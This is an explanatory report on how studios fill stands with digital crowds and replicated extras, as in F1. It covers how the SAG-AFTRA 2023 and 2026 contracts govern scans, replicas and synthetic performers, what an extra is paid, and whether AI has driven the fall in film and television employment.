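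To animate a crowd, artists build a set of digital people, dress them in different clothes and give them short movements, such as clapping or waving a flag. Software scatters thousands of these figures through the stands and starts their movements at different moments, so they don't clap in unison. The movements often come from motion capture, in which cameras or sensors record a real person moving, but an animator can also create them by hand. Some crowd programs give each figure simple rules, such as turning to follow a passing car. These rules don't require machine learning, though people sometimes call them AI.

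A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real performer's face, body or voice. A crew typically copies an extra by photographing them from many angles at once. Software reconstructs the shape of the body from the pictures, and artists add a digital skeleton so they can move the copy. They can then seat any number of copies anywhere and film them with a moving virtual camera, which tiling doesn't allow.

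The newest method uses an image or video generator to fill the seats with invented people, for instance by extending a picture of a half-empty stand. Nobody has to come to the set, although the generator's training pictures included real people.

| Method | Needs a real person | Needs AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling | Yes | No |
| Animated crowd | Only if the movements come from motion capture | No |
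| Scanned replica | Yes | No, though AI can help |
| Crowd made by generative AI | Not on the production | Yes |

Viewers may not be able to tell these methods apart in a wide shot, so Foster's example of replicated extras is good evidence that studios copy people, but not that they use AI to do it.

### The crowds in F1

*F1* contains digital crowds. Benning reports that ILM's artists added 1990-era spectators to the Brands Hatch shots in Hayes's dream. He also mentions crowds added to empty grandstands. According to The Art of VFX, a website about visual effects, the film's effects teams also built grandstands and handled "crowd creation and animation".

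The word "animation" suggests digital figures rather than tiling. Neither account says whether the artists scanned anyone or used motion capture, and neither mentions generative AI.

It is hard to say how many extras lost work as a result. Much of *F1* shows real race spectators, whom the production didn't need to hire. Without digital crowds, Kosinski might have filmed more of them, or kept the empty seats out of the shot. The dream is a clearer case. Nobody at a modern race is dressed for 1990, so the production would have had to hire and costume extras to fill those stands with real people.

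The rules of SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors, probably wouldn't have protected extras in England. A SAG-AFTRA guide (2024) lists the places where one of the union's two sets of terms for extras applies, including Los Angeles, Hawaii and Las Vegas. Those terms could cover extras in the film's Las Vegas race, but not a crowd in England.

### What the 2023 contract required

Scanning extras was one of the main disputes in the 2023 actors' strike. The Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards* says that the studios wanted to scan extras, pay them for half a day and then use the replicas for any purpose. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the studios, denied the union's version of this claim. AMPTP's *Statement from Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* said that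 the group's proposal at the time let a company use a replica only in the film that had employed the extra. Any other use would need the extra's consent and a negotiated payment. The final contract closely matches that description, but this doesn't prove that the studios' earlier offers did.

SAG-AFTRA's contract, the *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), requires a producer to tell a background actor about a scan at least 48 hours ahead, or at the time of booking if that is later. The actor must consent by signing or initialling a clear, separate statement. If the actor is already working that day, the scan counts as work time. If not, the actor earns a full day's pay for the scan, unless the producer already owes the actor money for that day, such as a travel allowance.

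The producer also needs consent to put the replica in new scenes, and must give a reasonably specific description of the planned use. However, no further payment is due for using it in the same film. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, the union's guide for members, explains that the payment for creating the replica covers that use too. There are two main exceptions:

- If the replica takes a principal role, the extra earns at least the minimum rate for a performer with a speaking part, for every day the work would have taken in person.
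- If the producer wants to use the replica in another film, it must ask for consent again and negotiate a fee of at least the extra's daily minimum. It can't get this consent when it first hires the extra.

A producer therefore can't rely on a broad permission in the paperwork extras sign on the day. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024) told an extra whose form allowed use of a "simulated likeness and voice" that this wording was void where it conflicted with the contract. The studio owns the scan but still needs the extra's consent to use it.

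In the same bulletin, the union answers a complaint close to Foster's. An extra had noticed that the contract paid for one day of scanning but not for using the scan, even though a complicated scene could take several days to film. The union replied that studios cannot use replicas to avoid hiring the required number of human extras. It argued that a studio has little reason to pay for expensive replicas to do the work of people who will be on set anyway.

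*The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract* (Hochfeld, 2026) reports that this protection covers only the first 85 extras on a cinema film and, since July, the first 26 on a television programme, up from 25. A studio filling a stadium can't replace the first 85 with replicas, but it doesn't have to hire anyone under the union's terms for the thousands of other seats. The protection is therefore weakest for huge crowds, which studios have the most reason to copy.

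The contract also bars a producer from using an extra's replica to avoid hiring that extra. If a producer breaks the rules, the union can take the claim to arbitration, but the arbitrator can only award money and could not order the studio to remove the copied crowd from the film.

### The terms since 1 July 2026

The 2023 contract expired on 30 June 2026, the day Foster spoke. She hoped that unions would step in, and the actors' union had already negotiated the next contract. The union's members approved it on 4 June, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)*. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports a turnout of 19.25%. The new contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030.

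The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the main changes on AI. The most important change for extras gives replicas made without a scan the same protections as scanned ones. The 2023 definition covered only replicas made with the extra's physical participation, but studios can now build one from footage shot for the film itself.

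A producer must now have a business reason for scanning an extra and be able to explain it if asked, but doesn't have to volunteer it. The producer must also limit access to replicas and take reasonable steps to keep them secure. During a strike, it can't use a replica for work that needs the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do. Otherwise, a studio could have kept filming with copies of the people on strike.

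The contract has separate rules for wholly synthetic performers, which it now calls "synthetics". These are figures made by generative AI that look like real people but are not recognisable as anyone in particular. No human actor voices them or has been hired for the role. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" who caused an uproar in Hollywood in 2025. Under the 2023 contract, a studio that wanted to use a synthetic performer in place of a union performer had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any".

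The studios have now also agreed to a principle that strongly favours human performances. They say they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A producer has to show that it adds this value over both a real actor in person and a digital replica of that actor. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human would have earned.

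The Writers Guild's new agreement changes much less. According to a WGA summary, the agreement, which runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, keeps all the AI protections of 2023, including those on credit and disclosure. It adds that companies that license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the agreement does not guarantee payment.

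The actors won a similar right to notice and discussion, but it applies only when an unaffiliated company pays a studio and the AI system is available to the public. It would probably not apply to a licence like the one for *A River Runs Through It*, which was for work on one actor in one film.

### Pay for an extra who appears 20 times

AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) lists the current minimum for an extra as $231 a day. It was $224 until the end of June. Suppose a studio hires one extra for a day at the minimum, without overtime, and the finished film shows this person in 20 different seats.

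| Case | Extra's pay |
|---|---|
| Foster's rule, with a day's pay for each appearance | $4,620 |
| Contract: the crew films the extra in 20 seats in one day | $231 |
| Contract: the crew scans the extra during that working day | $231 |
| Contract: the extra comes back on another day for the scan | $462 |
| Contract: the studio also uses the replica in a second film | At least $231 more |

Under Foster's rule, the studio would pay the same total wages as if it had hired 20 different extras, though it would have fewer people to feed, dress and transport. Employers also pay pension and health contributions on extras' wages, at 21.5% since 6 September 2026, according to SAGindie. These would add about $993 under Foster's rule and about $50 for a single day's work.

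The gap is much larger for a whole crowd. If a studio hires 85 extras for one day and films each in 20 seats, it gets a crowd of 1,700. At the minimum rate, the extras would earn $19,635 in total under the contract and $392,700 under Foster's rule.

Her rule would make the copied extra much better off, but it would help the other 19 people who might have had a day's work only if the studio decided that copying was no longer worthwhile and hired them. The studio could also switch to animated or AI-generated people who resemble nobody, so no one could claim the fee. The union's requirement that studios hire a minimum number of humans protects jobs more directly, but only up to that number.

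By "use my actor 20 times", Foster probably meant 20 copies within one film, since she was answering a question about replacing people and had just described crowd scenes. The contract offers much less for those copies than for use in 20 separate films. If she meant 20 films, the contract already comes close to her rule, because the extra would earn at least $231 per film, or at least $4,620 in total, and could refuse any use after the first film.

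### Where the contract is unclear

The terms on replicas of extras exclude "tiling", but the 2023 text doesn't define the word. Summaries by the Association of Talent Agents and Hochfeld of the 2026 changes list no change to this exclusion, so it seems to remain in force. The term was clear enough when tiling meant joining separate pieces of film, but software could now cut an extra out of a shot, turn their head, change their coat and make them clap at a different moment. A studio could call this tiling, which needs no consent under these terms, while the union could call it a replica made without a scan.

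Another problem is that, under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 text, a replica's purpose must be to show an extra in a scene in which they "did not actually appear". An extra who sat in one seat did appear in the scene, so a studio could argue that the other 19 copies are not replicas. Even if they are, the studio needs no consent when the footage remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". If the script asks for a packed grandstand, filling it with copies arguably meets that condition. An arbitrator would also have to consider an older clause on doubling extras digitally, which the contract leaves in place.

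In its summary of the 2026 changes, the Association of Talent Agents says that a replica of an extra made without a scan counts as an "Employment Based Digital Replica". The 2023 contract used that term for replicas of principal performers, who are paid when a studio uses their replica for work they would otherwise have done in person. The association may be using the term loosely, but if it isn't, extras might be able to claim pay for the use of such replicas in the same film. They still wouldn't earn 20 days' pay for 20 copies, because principals are paid for the days the work would have taken, and an extra could sit in 20 seats in one day.

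The contract sets a minimum fee for a second film but doesn't say whether the fee covers one copy or 20, or one scene or several. Extras can negotiate a fee per copy, though few have much bargaining power.

The contract's rules on synthetic performers don't cover a traditionally animated crowd that contains no copies of real people, because its definition of generative AI excludes ordinary computer graphics. Somebody may have performed the clapping and cheering for motion capture, but the 2023 contract excludes people hired for that work.

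If generative AI made the crowd, the rules on synthetics might apply. But the 2023 version applied only when a synthetic replaced a "performer" whom the studio would have engaged under the contract, and elsewhere the contract usually treats performers and background actors as separate groups. Beyond the first 85 people, the studio also wouldn't have had to hire anyone under the contract. The union could argue that a face in the stands is a human role, but a studio could reasonably dispute that.

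### The studios' case and the union's reply

The studios' best argument for copying extras is that they have long done so openly. The 2023 contract acknowledges that producers have "historically used digital technologies to replicate or alter" performers and lets them continue, consistent with their past practice. Its exclusion for tiling protects one such technique. To the studios, Foster was proposing a large new charge for something the union had agreed to let them keep doing.

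The obvious reason to copy extras is to save money, and Saperstein also gives this reason in reporting Foster's answer. A studio could add that an extra who sits in 20 seats during one shift has done one day's work. Some films could not afford to fill a stadium at $231 a seat, so a ban on copying, or a charge as high as Foster's, might lead to smaller scenes and no additional jobs. This is a fair objection to paying for every copy, but a weaker one to paying a smaller fee, because the studio benefits from the extra's likeness each time it uses a copy instead of paying another person.

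Safety is a stronger argument against hiring extras in some scenes. No responsible producer would have put them in the stands for a real version of the Las Vegas crash in *F1*. The 2023 contract's rules on using replicas of principal performers don't apply when a studio shows something that a person couldn't do without serious risk to life or health.

The union was expected to propose that a production using a synthetic performer pay into a fund what it would have paid an actor, an idea known as the "Tilly Tax". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reported that two studio sources called this a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical. Studios have generally been reluctant to agree to rules for a technology before they have used it. The union has reason to want those rules early, since it will have less power to change a practice once studios have built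 their budgets around it.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said that producers justify synthetic performers by citing things that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a human. He answered that a digital replica of a real actor could do nearly all of those things, and the actor would keep the right to consent and be paid. His argument is good for individual roles but weaker for extras, because a studio may owe them nothing more for using their replicas in the same film.

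He also argued that the rules would discourage studios even though nobody has defined "significant additional value". Notice, bargaining and a possible arbitration would take about a month, and a producer couldn't be sure of winning. "That uncertainty is itself a deterrent," he said. A month's delay could well put off a producer who wants a synthetic in a leading role, but it would matter much less to one who wants a few thousand faces in a grandstand. Artists can add those faces months after filming, and the producer can argue that the rule doesn't apply to them.

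## Whether AI is reducing film employment

Foster was right that the film industry is "getting rid of a lot of jobs". American companies that make films and television programmes employed about 31% fewer people in 2025 than in 2022, the last full year before the strikes. But there is little evidence that AI caused much of the fall. Some concept artists and assistant editors have probably lost work to AI, but the strikes, cutbacks by streaming services and the move to cheaper locations explain far more of the losses.

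### How many jobs have gone

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) gives monthly employment in film and video production, which includes television. Employment peaked at 289,100 jobs in October 2022 and had fallen to 185,200 by February 2026, a preliminary figure. Single months can mislead (the January figure was 15,000 higher than February's), so the first row of the table averages all 12 months of each year. The local figures come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' two *All Employees* series for Los Angeles County and New York City.

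| Jobs | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US film and video production | 280,100 | 193,300 | −31% |
| Los Angeles County, film and sound recording | 149,900 | 101,100 | −33% |
| New York City, film and sound recording | 55,400 | 44,200 | −20% |

These figures count only payroll jobs, so they exclude self-employed people, who do much of the work on films. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Employment for Information* index, which includes them, fell by only 16% over the same three years. It also covers cinemas, where employment hardly changed.

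Measuring from 2022 makes the fall look larger because that was a boom year. Production companies employed an average of 243,700 people in 2019, before the pandemic, and the 2025 figure is 21% lower.

The newest national figures cover a wider group that includes cinemas and the music business. Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that this group gained 1,700 jobs in November 2026, for a total of 331,700. TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* puts the total at 350,700 in March 2025, so the group lost about 5% of its jobs in 20 months. Los Angeles County had 97,400 film and sound jobs in April 2026, down from 99,600 a year earlier, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Los Angeles-Long Beach-Glendale Metropolitan Division* (2026).

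The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* page shows the unemployment rate among people who last worked in the industry rising from 7.9% in July 2026 to 19.3% in October. Yet employers reported only about 2,000 fewer jobs in October than in July. The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households, which reaches few film workers, so one month's jump doesn't prove mass layoffs.

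### Strikes, streaming and cheaper locations

The early job losses came too soon for AI to be their main cause. Production companies lost 37,300 jobs between October 2022, when employment peaked, and April 2023, the month before the writers' strike. ChatGPT was less than five months old by then, and video generators were still crude. The companies lost another 47,700 jobs by October 2023, as first the writers and then the actors went on strike. About 28,700 jobs had returned by February 2024.

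Employment then fell again, by 47,600 jobs over the next two years, about a fifth of the February 2024 total. Both strikes had ended before this decline. If AI has noticeably reduced film employment, the effect should be part of these losses.

However, streaming services were also cutting back during those two years. In the "Peak TV" period, they had competed for subscribers by paying for huge numbers of new series, but the subscriptions didn't cover the cost. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of California by the economic researchers Patrick Adler and Taner Osman, says that the companies then cut their production budgets substantially and have made far less since. Making fewer series means fewer jobs for writers, extras and editors, whether or not AI could do some of their work.

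Producers have also moved work out of Los Angeles. The county's share of American film and television jobs fell from 35% to 27% during 2023, according to an earlier Otis study reported by LAist. The strikes probably exaggerated this shift, since they hit Los Angeles hardest. But Otis College (2026) found that the county's film, television and sound companies lost another 10% of their jobs in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Losses in that sector explain why California's creative industries did worse than the country's that year.

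Moving a production from Los Angeles to Georgia wouldn't reduce the national total of film jobs, but moving it abroad would. *F1* is an American studio's film, but its crew shot much of it at circuits in England and other countries. Most of the local workers on those shoots would not appear in American employment figures.

### Testing for an effect of AI

Film, television and sound employment in California had fallen 29.6% since late 2022, and Adler and Osman concluded that AI was not responsible. They reasoned that if AI were the cause, the occupations most exposed to it would have lost the most jobs.

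They measured an occupation's exposure to AI in three ways: the share of its tasks that a language model could largely automate, how many of its work activities are highly exposed to AI, and how the abilities it requires compare with what AI can do. On all three measures, the most exposed quarter of creative occupations grew faster than the rest of the economy after ChatGPT's release. Employment rose for writers and artists but fell for actors and dancers, whose work seemed much less exposed.

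This is good evidence that AI has not eliminated most creative jobs, but weaker evidence about film. The most exposed group includes software developers, and in California's creative economy, new media companies employ more people than film, television and sound companies. "Writers" can also include people who have never worked on a script, so growth in corporate writing could hide a loss of screenwriting jobs. The measures also barely capture the main threat to actors, which is that a studio can copy an actor's face even if the actor's tasks are hard for a language model to do.

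The researchers also attributed about half of the 114,000 creative jobs California has lost since late 2022 to national trends, and the other half to factors specific to the state. Otis College tested whether faster adoption of AI could explain the Californian half, and found that the industries most exposed to AI had not done worse there than elsewhere. But the test doesn't examine the national half, where the losses would appear if studios across the country were replacing people with AI.

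The split is also hard to apply to film, which is not among the four sectors that the report lists as having the largest losses specific to California. The largest of these losses is 4,500 jobs, so nine sectors could account for at most 40,500 of the 57,000 lost jobs that the report attributes to California.

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from two sets of American job advertisements collected six months apart. Advertisements for creative professionals had increased, and more of them listed AI skills. Adobe also surveyed 1,433 creative workers and described the result as "redistribution rather than replacement". The study covers creative work in general, and Adobe sells AI tools to creative workers, so it has a commercial interest in reassuring them.

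### Evidence by occupation

The evidence on extras is mostly examples and predictions. Janice Min, who runs the entertainment news company The Ankler, told Masters of Scale in late 2025 that a film showing a fleet of soldiers landing in Normandy no longer had to hire 2,000 extras. Crowd replication reduced the need for extras before generative AI, but nobody seems to have counted how many days of work extras have lost to the newer tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists 19,410 actors working in film and sound in 2025 but doesn't list extras separately.

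Min expected voice work to suffer too, because software can now copy anyone's voice. This fear is reasonable, but it is again a prediction. In the better-known film examples, *Emilia Pérez* and *The Brutalist*, the filmmakers used AI to modify their actors' voices, not to replace the actors.

Among writers, Min was most worried about assistants, who take notes and read scripts while learning the trade. She said studios and producers now put scripts through GPT-5, and the "apprenticeship class" was shrinking. She guessed that 98% of writers had ChatGPT on a device. She gave no employment figures, and a drop in the number of series could also reduce assistant jobs. Still, her account explains how AI could reduce writing jobs without writing a finished script.

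The evidence about visual effects is better, because researchers have talked to the people doing the work. *The Limits of Disruption* (Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews with effects artists and an analysis of online news from January to June 2025. The artists used generative AI mainly to develop early ideas and make quick prototypes, and much less for the final images. This was partly because a professional effects system has to produce the same result each time it is given the same inputs. If a director asks for a slightly darker sky, for example, the car in the shot should stay the same. Copyright was another obstacle. Narayan and colleagues concluded that the tools were redistributing artists' work rather than replacing the artists.

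AI already does some routine effects tasks well, such as rotoscoping, which involves tracing a figure frame by frame to separate it from the background. Duke University notes that the makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used software from the AI company Runway to automate some of this work before ChatGPT existed. The consultancy Roland Berger says in *AI in VFX* (2026) that AI reduces the time and labour that structured, repeatable tasks require but doesn't remove the need for artists. Even so, a company that needs half as many hours of rotoscoping may hire fewer people to do it.

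Using AI can also create work. The owner of an effects company told Otis's researchers about a high-profile television production with 15 artists at workstations "fixing the AI", whose wages cancelled out the savings from using AI. The researchers interviewed more than 20 people in post-production, effects, animation, motion graphics and software between late 2025 and early 2026. None said that AI had replaced an entire role.

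One video editor who was interviewed came very close, however, saying, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore," and adding that the employer had recommended AI tools. The employer did not hire an assistant editor it once would have, whether or not the tools can do the work. The researchers thought that such cuts were not yet happening on a large scale, but they were interviewing people who still had work. Another editor admitted hiding their use of AI for fear of seeming expendable, so surveys may also underestimate how much people use it.

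Concept artists, who draw characters and settings before filming, have the clearest complaint. An industry report quoted by Animation Magazine says they have already lost work "traceable to image generators". That passage doesn't include a number of jobs, and the report also says most large studios and effects companies restrict AI on clients' projects. But image generators are well suited to concept art, because the pictures only need to suggest a design and won't appear in the film.

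*The Limits of Disruption* cites earlier research in which the savings from AI came mainly from early ideas, previsualisation and repetitive technical work. There seems to be no separate count of previsualisation artists, so the number who have lost jobs is unknown. Foster recommended AI as a small help to filmmakers with storyboards and previsualisation, but jobs in both are among those AI is most likely to reduce.

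### The forecast for 2026

*Future Unscripted* (Animation Guild, 2024), a study by the consulting firm CVL Economics, forecast in January 2024 that generative AI would "disrupt" about 204,000 American entertainment jobs by 2026. The firm surveyed 300 executives, managers and producers about what they expected, so its figures don't measure jobs already lost. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the Animation Guild and three other artists' organisations had commissioned the study. All four had reason to draw attention to the threat.

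The forecast for film, television and animation was 118,500 jobs, or 21.4% of the total, according to The Decoder. Employment in film and video production fell by a similar percentage, 19.5%, from 230,200 in January 2024 to 185,200 in February 2026, but that alone does not show that the executives were right.

But the two percentages measure different things. CVL counted a job as disrupted if AI consolidated, replaced or eliminated a significant number of its tasks, even if the person kept the job. Its total was also much larger, at about 554,000 jobs. The later fall had other causes. A survey of how many workers' tasks had changed in this way could test the forecast, but none appears to have been published for 2026.

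According to Creative Bloq, the executives expected writers and actors to be among the least affected. Interviews since then do suggest larger changes in effects and preproduction than in screenwriting, although Min's account of writers' assistants is evidence to the contrary.

### What companies have said about job cuts

Few, if any, film studios or effects companies appear to have publicly named AI as their reason for cutting or adding jobs. The nearest case is Disney, which in April 2026 laid off nearly all of Marvel Studios' visual development team, the artists who design the look of its films before shooting. The Week's *Disney lays off nearly the entire Visual Development team at Marvel Studios* (2026) reports that a small group would remain to hire outside contractors for each project.

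Disney's chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, told employees that the company needed "a more agile and technologically-enabled workforce". Fans took this as a reference to AI, Kotaku reported. Sources at Marvel instead attributed the layoffs to its decision to make fewer films and series, and denied that AI was replacing the artists. Both explanations could be partly true. In TechRepublic's *Former Disney Animator*, Tom Bancroft, who used to animate for Disney, said the layoffs reflected a wider change in how studios make animated and effects-heavy stories. Bancroft knows the industry well but was not involved in Disney's decision to lay off staff.

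Other companies have given ordinary business reasons for cuts. The German effects studio Trixter told Wolters (2025) in November 2025 that it was "downsizing" some teams because of "the current market contraction", and denied a rumour that it had dismissed most of its artists. Early in 2026 Sony decided to close Pixomondo, an effects company that had worked on *Game of Thrones*. AnimationXpress' *Sony Pictures Entertainment to shut down multiple award-winning VFX giant Pixomondo* (2026) treated the closure as another blow to a struggling business.

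Business was unstable for effects companies even without AI. VFX Voice reports that the effects and animation business grew 9.3% in the second half of 2024, then shrank 7.6% in the first half of 2025. Companies that hired during the growth would have had reason to lay people off a few months later.

Min also thought many studios were making "anticipatory layoffs", cutting staff because they expected AI to save money later. If so, people could lose their jobs to AI before it was able to do the work. Company statements can't show how common this is, because a studio worried about its unions may avoid mentioning AI, while one that wants to impress investors may credit AI with savings the studio would have made anyway.

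### Fewer workers per film, or more films

AI could reduce the number of people needed for each film and still increase film employment if studios used the savings to make enough additional films. Min described lack of money as the main reason films don't get made, which suggests that lower costs could lead to more films. People Matters reports that some creators claim to have cut the cost of animation projects by up to 90%. At those prices, people who previously couldn't raise the money might make a film and hire others to help.

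But the savings would have to lead to many more films. Suppose a studio spends $300 million a year on three $100 million films, and $60 million of each budget goes to the crew. AI then cuts crew costs by 30%, to $42 million, and each film costs $82 million. If the studio spent all its savings on more films, it could make about 3.7 a year and would pay their crews $154 million in total, down from $180 million, because part of the savings would go to stars, locations and equipment for the additional films. To keep crew pay at $180 million, it would have to make about 4.3 films and increase its total spending by 17%. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of the AI itself.

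A studio would spend more only if it expected audiences to pay for the additional films, and streaming services have recently been spending less. A studio can also keep the savings as profit, and one with large debts, such as Warner Bros. Discovery when Min spoke, has a strong reason to do so. The crews' union, IATSE, accepts AI as a tool for its members as long as they don't lose jobs to it, according to Duke University. The example above suggests that this condition will be difficult to meet unless the number of films grows.

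New films might also employ different people. Min expected established creators to do well and newcomers to miss their chance. Otis's annual update estimates that the number of creative professionals in California grew by 2.1% in 2025, while creative companies cut support jobs. That estimate comes partly from a forecasting model and covers all creative industries, not just film, but it is consistent with the film industry needing more designers and fewer assistants in the future.

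Total employment falls both when studios make fewer films and when each film needs fewer people, so it can't show which side is right. It is more useful to compare the number of productions and the hours of paid work on each, for productions of similar size and type.

| Cause | Number of US productions | Hours per production | Total US hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming services order less | Falls | Changes little | Falls |
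| Producers move abroad | Falls, but rises elsewhere | Changes little | Falls |
| AI replaces crew | Changes little | Falls | Falls |
| AI makes many more films affordable | Rises sharply | Falls | Holds steady or rises |

Official productivity figures offer some evidence on whether AI is reducing film employment, but they aren't detailed enough to settle the question. Output per hour in film and sound recording rose by 21% in 2023 and 6.7% in 2024. In 2023 output grew by 3.7% while hours of work fell sharply, and in 2024 both fell, but hours fell faster. The larger rise came during the strikes, when studios could keep earning money from finished films while almost nobody was making new ones, so it may not be due to AI.

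Payroll records would be better evidence, because they show how many hours editors, effects artists and extras worked on each film. Researchers could then compare productions that used AI heavily with similar ones that didn't. They would also need records from the effects companies, since much of the work AI is changing happens outside the studio.
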